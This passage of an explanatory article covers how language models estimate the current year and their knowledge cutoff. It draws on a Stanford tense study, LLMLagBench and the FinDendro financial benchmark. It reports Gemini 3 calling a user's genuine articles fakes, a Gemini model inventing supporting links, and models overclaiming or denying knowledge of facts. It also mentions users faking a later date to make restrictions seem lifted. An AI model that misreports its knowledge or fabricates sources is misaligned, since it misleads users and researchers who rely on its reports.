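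Further articles would help if each were independent of the last. Two more, each multiplying the odds by 100, would bring this model to 91%. But someone who has faked one article will probably fake the next, so a trickster is about as likely as an honest user to produce a second article. The second article therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged. This would explain why Karpathy's additional evidence didn't persuade Gemini 3.

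Web search results are different because the user doesn't control them. Suppose a search is ten million times more likely to return a whole internet's worth of news from 2025 if it is 2025 than if it isn't. That is enough to overcome even this model's starting point. Now suppose the model thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in a test with fake search results too. The results are then only about 100 times more likely if it is 2025, and the model remains doubtful, much as Gemini 3 did in February.

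| What the overconfident model has seen | Odds multiplied by | Chance it gives to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.001% |
| One article from the user | 100 | 0.1% |
| More articles from the same user | about 1 | 0.1% |
| Then a search, with no suspicion of a test | 10,000,000 | 99.99% |
| Or a search, with a 1% suspicion of a test | 100 | 9% |

Nobody has shown that Gemini 3 carries out such a calculation. The example shows only that one bad assumption is enough to produce the pattern in these conversations, even if every later step is sound.

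If a model gives the true year zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because any number times zero is zero. Gemini 2.5 came close to this in April 2025, in the forum thread about the programmer's script. After the programmer stated the date, the model considered in its reasoning that he had made a typo, that he was mistaken, that he was testing it, or that his machine's clock was wrong, but not that he was right. Another user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* reported playing along until the model accepted that he was sending it information from the future. It had accepted that he knew about 2025, but still believed the current year was 2024.

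Some suspicion is reasonable, since users sometimes lie and some developers give models false dates, including the one who wanted test runs to stay on February 6, 2026. But an unexpected date is evidence of a test only if such dates are more common in tests than in ordinary use. Almost every real conversation with a released model takes place after its cutoff, so a date before the cutoff would be the suspicious one.

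Gemini 3 may have wrongly rejected 2025 as the current date because of its training data. Pre-training text mentions dates after the cutoff mostly in forecasts, plans and science fiction. A model could learn from this that text set in 2026 is usually made up, unless post-training corrects the impression.

### Stating the date, searching and retraining

The easiest remedy is to state the date and advise the model on how to use it. The November 9 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has the same date slot as the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The model's knowledge cutoff is the end of May 2026, and the prompt also tells it to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check by searching. A model following that instruction could have told Karpathy that it couldn't verify his articles, instead of calling them fakes.

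The prompt includes a separate notice about one event. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. According to the notice, Claude Opus 5 knows about this only from the prompt, because it happened after the cutoff, and should not deny it. A notice works for an event that the developer expects users to ask about, but no prompt can list everything that has happened since May.

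Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the date slot appears only once in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a few lines from the end. Willison thinks this makes sense for caching, in which a company processes the unchanging first part of a prompt once and reuses the result. A time near the top would change the text early on, leaving less of the prompt to reuse. Anthropic also adds instructions that it does not publish, so Claude may receive more information about dates than the public prompt shows.

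Google recommends that developers tell Gemini 3 Flash to follow the provided date when it writes search queries, and that they add "Remember it is 2026 this year." The date matters in queries because a model that defaults to 2024 may search for "best laptops 2024" and find pages that seem to confirm that year. The added sentence will become false on January 1, 2027, in every application whose developer forgets to change it.

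Bing and Gemini 3 can repeat the correct date and still reason as though it were false. Bing gave the correct date before arguing against it, and Gemini 3 had the right date in its prompt for both Blair and the February user. It is therefore an open question whether stating the date changes a model's deeper sense of what year it is.

Search provides evidence that a user cannot easily forge, and Google recommends turning it on whenever a model may need recent facts. Search ended Karpathy's argument at once, but it was not enough in the February examples, where the model found accurate news and then doubted it.

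The remaining option is training, and the most specific proposal made in response to the February examples was to give the model a document about what being an AI model is like. The document would explain that the model's knowledge will at some point be months out of date, and that search results will then surprise it as they would surprise someone who had spent those months in a cave. The person who proposed this also suggested training several small add-ons to the model's weights, each for a different period, and switching to a new one every month.

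The first idea addresses the bad starting assumption directly. A developer could include practice conversations set three months, a year and three years after the cutoff, in which the right response is to accept the date and carry on. The monthly add-ons seem less useful because they would put only an approximate date into the weights. A system prompt can already give the exact date, and a model trained on the practice conversations should be more likely to accept it.

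Training a model to accept later dates carries a risk, because a user might falsely claim that it is 2035 to get the model to treat a contract as expired or a restriction as lifted. A date in an operator's system prompt therefore deserves more trust than one in a pasted document, and a date 14 months after the cutoff needs much less support than one ten years after it.

Evidence about models released in 2026 is thin. In the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes asking Gemini, in Google's Antigravity programming tool, to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add links supporting some statements about a war, but every link was invented. It then wrote that it had treated 2026 as the future. The consumer version of Gemini gave the same user several good, current links. The user does not name the exact model, so it may date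 from 2025, and the consumer version may have done better only because it could search.

Anthropic's notice about the suspension is at most indirect evidence. It suggests that in November 2026 the company still thought a recent model might deny a real event from after its cutoff, but Anthropic may have added the warning as a precaution without having seen the error.

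## The Stanford study of how models encode the current year

A model might have more than one estimate of the current year. If stating the date changed only one of them, the model could repeat the correct date and still reason as though it were wrong, as Bing and Gemini 3 did. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, compared the year implied by a model's grammar with the year the model gives when asked. After post-training, the two usually agree to within a year, but they come from different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

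### One year from grammar, another from a direct answer

The associative current year is based on verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will almost certainly continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2090 there", it will favor "is", "are" or "will". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could add up the probabilities for each group and find the year at which the balance tips. The associative current year is

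the first year y for which P(is, are or will after "In y there") > P(was or were after "In y there")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the past forms 60% and the present and future forms 35% after "In 2022 there", but 40% and 55% after "In 2023 there". Its associative current year would be 2023. The researchers group present and future together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

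The declarative current year is the average of a model's answers to ten direct prompts, rounded to a whole year. A model that follows instructions gets prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" A base model, which has only been through pre-training, may not treat a question as something to answer, so it gets openings to complete, such as "Today, the year is". If seven prompts produce 2023 and three produce 2021, the average is 2022.4, so the declarative current year is 2022, which none of the answers gave. The researchers therefore also report how widely the answers vary.

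### What verb tense reveals about the training data

The researchers measured the associative current year in 13 base models with cutoffs between September 2020 and December 2023. On average, it differed from the cutoff by 0.85 years. An older method estimates the cutoff by finding which dated version of the same texts a model predicts best. Its estimates were off by 2.71 years.

Most of that advantage comes from newer models. For the five with a cutoff of September 2020, the older method missed by six months and the tense test by about five on average. For the other eight, the older method missed by about four years and the tense test by just over one. The tense test gave the right year for four of the 13 models, too early a year for eight, and too late a year for one. The early errors are consistent with the sparse coverage of the months just before a cutoff.

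Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to nine months. More than half of the total error came from OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which did not switch tense until January 2029. The other 12 models missed by less than five months on average.

The shift from past to present tense also appeared in two other tests, so the result does not depend on one odd sentence opening. The first test used six other openings, including "In the magic show in 2019, there magically", with a much longer list of verbs. The second used 12 sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and compared the probability of each whole sentence in the past and present tense.

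OLMo2's developers publish its training data, so the researchers could also check where the associative year comes from. The model is pre-trained first on a large collection of web text, then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. From the first stage to the second, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the 1B version (about a billion weights) and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7B version. The researchers then counted how often "In [year] there" preceded each verb in samples of the training text. Applying the same definition to these counts gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The stages also differ in quality, but the matching shift in the counts makes dates the likelier cause.

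Even a table of word counts, which has no representation of the present, has an associative current year, because people write "is" about the year they are living in and "was" about earlier years. A model that has learned this pattern has learned roughly when most of its training text was written, which is useful for estimating its cutoff. This doesn't show whether the model treats that time as *now*.

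### How post-training supplies an answer

Base models are much worse at stating the year. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. It assigned an average probability of only 6% to the years it gave.

The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. After this step, OLMo2-1B answered all ten prompts with 2023, at an average probability of 60%. That was its cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning data. Later steps of post-training hardly changed the answer.

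Two experiments separated the effect of learning to follow instructions from the effect of the dates in the training examples. In the first, the researchers removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model consistently answered 2021, so learning to follow instructions made the answers consistent without changing them to 2023.

In the second experiment, they kept all the examples and shifted every number that could be a year by a fixed amount. When they added 200, the model gave the current year as 2223. They trained eight models this way. Seven gave exactly the intended year, and the eighth was one year off.

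The ordinary post-trained model consistently answered 2023, but this was a poor guess. Fine-tuning had taught it the year of its cutoff without allowing for the delay before people used it.

### Looking for the year inside a model

A model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Researchers can test whether a simple formula, called a linear probe, can recover a date from those numbers. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used this technique on Llama-2 models, but cautions that a model may not use the information a probe can recover.

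Price and others (2024) also examined whether a model's internal activity differs between past and future events. Telling past from future is closer to locating oneself in time than attaching dates to names is. But if "future" means after the training cutoff, future events are also unfamiliar to the model, because its training text cannot report them. A difference in activity might therefore reflect familiarity rather than a representation of the present.

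Van Adrichem and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to see whether its output changed. For example, after OLMo2-7B has processed the year in "In 1850, there" but before it predicts "was", the researchers might replace one component of its activity with the same component from a separate run on "In 3200, there". If the model now favors "will", that component influences its choice of tense.

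The component is a direction, here a particular weighted sum of the numbers in the list. A search over about 20,000 pairs of prompts found a direction that controlled tense in layers 4 to 22, just after the model has read the last part of the year in the prompt. Swapping a single value along this direction could change the tense from past to future. A randomly chosen direction gave the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, which is the share of pairs where both years called for the same tense anyway. In a copy of the model with random weights, the search found no direction that controlled tense.

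It is less clear that the direction represents time. The researchers also took the component from arithmetic prompts such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", in which 1789 is not a year. In several early layers, the swap still produced the intended tense more than 90% of the time, so the direction there may simply track the size of a four-digit number. The success rate fell in later layers, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the representation becomes more specific to dates there.

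They also switched off parts of the model one at a time to see which affected the result. For tense, the early layers mattered most where the model processed the year, and the late layers mattered most where it processed the final word. Models recall facts in a similar way. To complete "The capital of France is", a model retrieves something it associates with France, and here it retrieves a tense it associates with a year.

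The researchers found no comparable pattern for direct answers. They used four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", with ten versions of each. The parts that mattered were fairly similar across versions of the same wording but differed between wordings. Often the first word of the prompt had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time.

This negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one for tense. The researchers measured only the first three digits of the year, so they could not have detected a change from 2023 to 2021. They also seem to have used the base version of OLMo2-7B, which had not had the training that makes direct answers consistent. A post-trained model might have a more stable mechanism.

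### Trying to move both years at once

If the two years depend on different parts of a model, a developer who updates one may leave the other unchanged. The researchers tested this by trying to move OLMo2-1B to each of 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250. They first trained a version of it with a system prompt that gave the current year as 2023, then changed the year in the prompt.

The declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%, or six of the 351. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 regardless of the year given in the prompt. If the prompt gives the year as 1950, a model in this condition will answer that it is 1950 but then continue "In 1990 there" with "was". The special training helped with direct answers, since a version without it gave the right year only about half the time.

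The researchers also tried fine-tuning and weight editing. For fine-tuning, they used the eight models they had trained on shifted years. For weight editing, they made small, targeted changes to the weights, with one edit aimed at the direct answer and another at the link between years and tense. The results below list the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target year | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the answer | Edit aimed at tense |
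|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit worked well on the year it targeted and left the other year almost unchanged. The researchers report the two edits separately, so a natural next step would be to apply both to one model, or to combine the tense edit with a system prompt that states the year.

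Fine-tuning came within a year of the target on both measures for 2029 and 2041, but this may overstate its success, because both models did poorly on another of the researchers' scores. That score compares a model's tense probabilities for every year from 1900 to 2250 with those of an ideal model, which would be certain of the past tense before the target year and of the present or future from then on. A perfect match scores 0, and giving both tenses equal odds in every year would score 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. The model aimed at 2029 scored 0.81 and the one aimed at 2041 scored 1.24, both worse than equal odds.

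The large errors must come from years after the associative year. That is the *first* year in which present and future forms overtake the past, so the past tense was correctly ahead in every earlier year. These models switched tense at about the right time, but they often went back to "was" for later years and so did not consistently treat them as the future.

Prompting gave more varied results in other models. The researchers stated each of the 351 target years in the system prompts of nine more models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, as well as a larger OLMo2. This is a selection of the results:

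| Model | Declarative year matched | Associative year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A model whose associative year never changed would match one target in 351, or 0.3%, so the two middle-sized Qwen models barely responded. Qwen3.5-27B is the clearest exception. Its declarative year was right for every target, and its associative year was also right for 53.3% of them. The paper's conclusion that no existing method updates both years at once is therefore too strong for this model, although the method is still unreliable because it fails for nearly half the targets.

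In Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, the prompt shifted the associative year more often than the declarative one, which is evidence against the idea that tense is always harder to change. The scoring may partly explain this result, because the declarative year is an average of several answers and only an exact match counts, so one stray answer can cause a miss.

### What the tense test can show about larger assistants

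The Stanford study makes it possible that Gemini 3's behavior came from a conflict between a stated date and an older year embedded in its grammar, but it did not test this explanation. The largest models in the study have about 27 billion weights, and size did not predict how models responded. The researchers also did not examine whether models whose associative year is hard to change are more likely to reject real news. That would require testing the same models for both.

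The tense test can also be hard to run on the largest models, because it needs the probabilities of particular words, which companies often do not provide. Herel, Bartek and Mikolov (2024) mention in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* that researchers can instead give the model the same prompt many times and count its outputs. Post-training might affect such a test, because an assistant is trained to follow instructions and may comment on a sentence fragment instead of completing it. For post-trained models, the Stanford researchers therefore phrased the tense test as an instruction.

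Another indirect test does work on commercial assistants. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. People tend to make finer distinctions near their own position than farther away, so the researchers looked for the period in which a model rated neighboring years as least alike. This gave 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B.

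The last figure is hard to reconcile with the tense test, which put a smaller Llama 3.1 model at 2022. The models differ in size and post-training, but a gap of 12 years suggests the two tests measure different things. Neighboring years might seem distinct because people have written a lot about each, whether or not they are close to the present. Li and colleagues acknowledge that other factors influence their estimates, and use 2025 as the reference year for every model in their main analyses.

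A model's factual answers can imply yet another current year. The Stanford researchers asked OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave an answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and one that had been correct earlier 81% of the time. The same models' use of verb tense implied current years of 2023 and 2024. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of the questions.

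Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues had already found in *Set the Clock* (2024) that models favor old facts. They tested Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, on thousands of questions whose answers change over time, and its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Fine-tuning it on answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, even though the prompts did not mention a date. Fine-tuning can therefore move the period from which a model draws its facts toward a target, which it did not do for the associative year in most of the Stanford experiments.

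A date in the input can also affect which facts a model treats as likely. When Herel and colleagues varied the date at the start of a sentence, Llama 3.1 8B switched between Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the more probable president, in line with their terms. A fixed link between years and verbs is therefore only one possible reason Gemini 3 might resist a stated date. The facts it recalls and whether it treats the user as reliable may matter more.

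### When "December" could be any December

Like tense, the custom of leaving out the year makes ordinary language depend on the present. Someone who asks what happened in December usually means the most recent one. In the forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a user put the title question to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, and asked for a one-word answer. The model answered yes. It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that the Black population of Alabama was enslaved in June.

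The user sent these questions without a system prompt, so the model had no stated date, but it didn't need one to answer. No mammoth was alive in the most recent December, whether that was in 2024 or 2026, and Obama left office in January 2017, long before the model existed. The model only had to recognize that the questions were about a recent December. In its reasoning, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the mammoth question to be about whether the species had ever lived through a December.

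The user suggests that undated training text may be to blame. People who read "in June" in an online comment know roughly when someone wrote it, but a model trained on the same comment may not. This would not explain why GPT-4o, an older model, more often answered as a person would. Commenters suggested that newer models take such a question for an exam question, for which an answer from history is a sensible guess. One commenter had trouble reproducing the errors in Anthropic's Claude app, where the system prompt includes the date.

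The mammoth example may also have its own cause. The forum post *why does chatgpt think mammoths were alive in december* reports that GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer about mammoths but correctly answered no for several other extinct species, including steppe bison and Steller's sea cows, and for *mainland* mammoths. The error probably comes from the many news articles about mammoths that survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, for thousands of years after the others died out. That doesn't explain the Obama or Alabama examples.

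GPT-4 made a more obvious mistake about the present in another example from the same post. When asked in 2025 whether there had been a US presidential election the previous week, it said yes and described the elections of November 7, 2023, then added that the next presidential election would be in 2024.

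## The FinDendro benchmark: do models know where their knowledge ends?

A model that estimates today's date from its knowledge cutoff has to know the cutoff first. But the date the developer states, the date at which tests show the model's knowledge declining and the date the model gives when asked can be years apart. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports all three for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: a stated cutoff of July 2024, a measured cutoff of September 2023 and a self-reported cutoff of September 2021. If the model added 14 months to its self-reported cutoff, it would place the present in November 2022, almost three years before OpenAI released it.

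### Old text in new training data

Developers assemble training data from many sources that end at different times. A company might combine a copy of Wikipedia from March with a crawl of the web from January, then publish a single cutoff. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, tested whether models' knowledge of a source matched its date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. They took the month whose versions a model predicted best as its measured cutoff for Wikipedia.

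Three families of models were trained on the Pile, a dataset that contains a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and their measured cutoff was also March 2020. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019. The researchers searched that data and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023.

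Old versions get in because a new crawl of the web also collects pages that nobody has updated for years. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excludes wikipedia.org, but other sites had copied its articles, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb best matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile avoided the problem partly because its creators deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, which outweighed the older versions.

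The researchers could trace these causes only because the training data was public. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, quotes one of the researchers in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) as saying that they tried the same methods on closed models but could not verify the results. The old copies also help explain why this method was less accurate than verb tense in the study by van Adrichem and colleagues. Perplexity on Wikipedia reveals the age of that text, which can be much older than the rest of the data.

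The last months before a cutoff are thinly covered for a different reason, which *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) calls "temporal inertia". Websites catch up with a change gradually, so the new fact may still be rarer in the training text than the old one. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions from daily news and found that accuracy fell faster after September 2021 in every model, including those with later cutoffs. It suggests that training datasets contain too much text from before that date, and that after ChatGPT became popular, more websites began blocking the programs that collect text.

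A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past it, because developers don't choose the date for people who need to keep test questions out of the training data. The paper recommends the model's release date as a strict upper limit, provided the developer doesn't add newer facts through the system prompt.

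Anthropic tries to be more precise by publishing two dates. According to the technology magazine Stuff, Claude's knowledge is most complete and reliable up to the first date, and its training data ends at the second. For Claude Fable 5.1, both dates fall in the same month. For Claude Sonnet 4, Pęzik and colleagues record a stated cutoff of January 2025, while Anthropic's help page says the training data runs to March 2025. January is probably the date for reliable knowledge, but Anthropic's transparency page applies the phrase "most extensive and reliable" to everything up to March.

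### More than one drop in the same model

Pęzik and colleagues used 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, to look for models' knowledge cutoffs. They asked about things that would have been hard to predict, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the correct one, and its grades agreed well with those of two human graders. An algorithm then searched for dates at which the average grade dropped, allowing for more than one per model.

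Claude Sonnet 4's average grade dropped twice. It was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text.

The drop in December 2024 is close to the stated cutoff and leaves the model with almost no correct answers, so it is probably a real boundary. The February 2023 drop is more doubtful. Thirteen of the 35 models in the study, from nine companies, show a drop in that month, and nine companies are unlikely to have all finished a stage of training together. The questions may have become harder at that point, or less news may have been available for training as websites blocked more crawlers.

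Refusals also complicate the measurement. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, even if its training data covers them. The model's grades would then drop at that date, although its knowledge extends past it.

### Why self-reported cutoffs tend to be early

Of the 23 models in the same study whose developers state a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the stated one, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, gave 2021, but its stated cutoff was August 2023.

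Thin coverage of the last months before the cutoff could produce errors in this direction. A model that judged its cutoff by how much it had read about each period would place it too early. But none of these studies tests that explanation, and it predicts errors of only a few months, while many of the models were off by more than a year.

It also doesn't explain why unrelated models gave the same dates. Three models besides GPT-3.5 gave its stated cutoff, September 2021, as their own, and at least four besides GPT-4o gave its stated cutoff, October 2023. Instead of estimating their own cutoffs, these models may have repeated dates from text in which ChatGPT, or someone writing about it, mentioned its cutoff.

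### Testing GPT-5 on inflation figures

Financial researchers want an accurate cutoff so that they can backtest a model, which means asking it to forecast, for example, inflation in past months and comparing its answers with what happened. The test is misleading if the model learned the outcomes in training. Researchers therefore use only the period after a stated cutoff, ask the model what it knows, or instruct it to answer as of a past date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called FinDendro to check whether any of these safeguards works.

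FinDendro consists of 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They include 1,353 monthly economic figures, such as unemployment and exchange rates, and 540 month-end share prices of large companies. The other 333 are monthly outcomes for the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The correct answer is the figure first published, because agencies often revise their figures.

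Each fact appears in three tasks. In one example, the fact is the US inflation rate for June 2023, and the possible answers are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

- **Value.** The model chooses one of the four figures.
- **Value and claim.** Each figure appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess, so there are eight options. One version asks the model to recall the figure and another asks it to predict the figure.
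- **Dated prediction.** The prompt tells the model to assume that today is May 31, 2023, and to answer "as you would on that date". The eight options are the same as in the prediction version.

A model could do well on many of these questions without knowing the answers. Repeating last month's figure works for 47% of the numerical questions, because figures such as unemployment often barely change from month to month. The researchers excluded those questions when they measured knowledge. They kept the June 2023 inflation question because inflation had been 4.0% in May, and a model that chose the figure closest to that would wrongly pick 3.4%.

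The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so always answering "unchanged" would score 78%. The researchers instead averaged the accuracies for increases, decreases and unchanged months, which lowers that score to one third. These controls left 1,007 numerical facts with four options and 333 decisions with three. Random guessing would score (1,007 × ¼ + 333 × ⅓) ÷ 1,340, or about 27%.

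To find a measured cutoff, the researchers set a threshold halfway between chance and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020:

threshold = 27% + ½ × (accuracy for 2015–2020 − 27%)

For a model that got 75% of those facts right, the threshold would be 51%. Its measured cutoff is the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Its claimed cutoff is the last quarter in which it claims knowledge at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020. The researchers also asked each model directly for its cutoff.

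| Model | Measured | Claimed | Self-reported | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct 2024 | Sep 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Oct–Dec 2024 | Jul 2024 | None |
| GPT-4o | Jan–Mar 2023 | Apr–Jun 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Apr–Jun 2021 | Jan–Mar 2023 | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 |

For GPT-5, all four dates are nearly the same. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B gave exactly the cutoff that Meta states, probably because Meta supplied it during post-training. But its knowledge of these facts ended in mid-2021, and its claims of knowledge didn't drop off until early 2023. For almost two years of data, it still claimed to know figures while doing little better than chance.

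Llama's gap may be specific to financial figures. In LLMLagBench, the same model's knowledge of news events dropped in February and September 2023, about two years later than in FinDendro. A major news event appears in thousands of articles, while the exact yen exchange rate for one month appears in few. A measured cutoff therefore applies only to the kind of fact tested, as Cheng and colleagues found for Wikipedia.

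The quarters in the table are also approximate. Only about 30 facts per quarter remain after the controls, and the researchers asked each question once, so each two-quarter average rests on about 60 answers. With so few answers, chance alone could move an accuracy of 50% up or down by 13 points. When the researchers lowered the threshold to one third of the distance from chance, the gap between knowledge and claims grew from one quarter to six for GPT-4o but hardly changed for Llama. They did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, or any version of Claude.

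### How much GPT-5 knows without claiming to

GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of the 1,340 facts that remained after the controls, but claimed to know only 38% of them. Qian and colleagues conclude that most of the leading models they tested underreport their knowledge. Two features of this comparison exaggerate the difference.

First, the 76% includes lucky guesses. If GPT-5 knew a share *k* of the facts and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be *k* + 27% × (1 − *k*). Setting this equal to 76% gives a *k* of about 67%. Second, the 38% covers all 2,226 facts, including the ones the researchers left out when they measured knowledge. They also report how often each model denied knowledge within the 1,340, so the two measures can be compared on the same facts.

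| Model | Right answers | Known, allowing for guesses | Claimed, all 2,226 facts | Claimed, same 1,340 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 52% |

On this rough calculation, GPT-5 still claims much less than it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o claim about as much as they know, and Llama claims more than twice what it knows. Two small Qwen models overclaim even more, claiming to know roughly 70% of the facts but getting 36% or 37% right.

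A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right about 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it said it didn't, so its claims were a poor guide to what it knew. GPT-4o's claims were a much better guide, with 83% and 34%. Part of the gap between the two percentages arises because models both know less and claim to know less about recent periods. Among facts from the same period, the gap shrank to 8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 39 for GPT-4o, and it was 18 for GPT-5.

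For backtesting, the facts that matter most are those a model knows but says it doesn't. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period up to its measured cutoff, yet it got 75% of those right. For facts after the cutoff, where it had to guess or extrapolate, it got 33% right. A researcher who kept only the questions GPT-5 said it couldn't answer would mistake much of its memory for forecasting skill.

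### Self-knowledge or caution?

GPT-5 may have denied knowing facts out of caution rather than because it misjudged what it knew. When it claimed to know a figure, it was right 95% of the time. A person who says "I know" only when nearly certain would show the same pattern, and would also get many of the questions right where they hadn't claimed to know the answer.

The share prices support this reading. GPT-5 picked the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of them. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but chose the correct $55.51. Choosing a price from a list of four is easier than recalling it, just as people can often recognize a name they couldn't have recalled. "I do not know this value" might be accurate for a model that could narrow the price down but not give it to the cent.

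The wording of the question also affected the claims. GPT-4o claimed to know 20% of the facts when asked to recall them and 33% when asked to predict them. For Llama, the share rose from 48% to 63%. A model's knowledge is the same under both prompts, so some of the difference must come from how it responds to the wording. The recall prompt specifies what to select if the model doesn't know the answer, which may make the model more likely to select that option.

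Asking models for probabilities would separate the two explanations better. If GPT-5 gave its answers about share prices an average 59% chance of being right, it would know how much it knew and say "I know" only when it was more confident. If the average were 27%, it would be unaware of its knowledge. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently when they can express degrees of confidence.

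Caution cannot explain Llama's results, since a cautious model would not claim to know figures from 2022 that it gets wrong. Caution also doesn't help a model find its own cutoff. If a model denies knowing most share prices from 2006 as well as those from 2026, it can infer little from its denials about when its knowledge ends.

### Pretending that it is an earlier date

The dated prediction task reduced GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy, which went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to almost zero and GPT-4o's from 33% to 4%, also with almost no change in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, claimed prior knowledge more often after the instruction, 46% of the time instead of 37%.

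GPT-5's denials may be appropriate, because the prompt called for them. Nobody knew June's inflation rate on May 31, 2023, so a model correctly answering as if it were that date should say that it doesn't know the outcome. But it should also get the figure wrong more often. GPT-5's accuracy on this task was 83% up to its measured cutoff and 39% after it. The lower figure is a better indication of how well it can forecast.

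In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) had also found that telling models to respect a historical date did not stop them from recalling economic data. They argue that no forecast about a period in the training data can establish a model's skill, because a right answer could equally have come from memory.

Instructions to forget work better for other kinds of questions. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B to act as though their knowledge ended at an earlier date. They used three sets of questions:

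- The 675 factual questions asked, for example, who the US president was. With a cutoff in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden. The models switched to the earlier answer 82.5% of the time.
- The 303 questions about meaning asked for definitions of words that have changed. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not the video app. The success rate was 70%.
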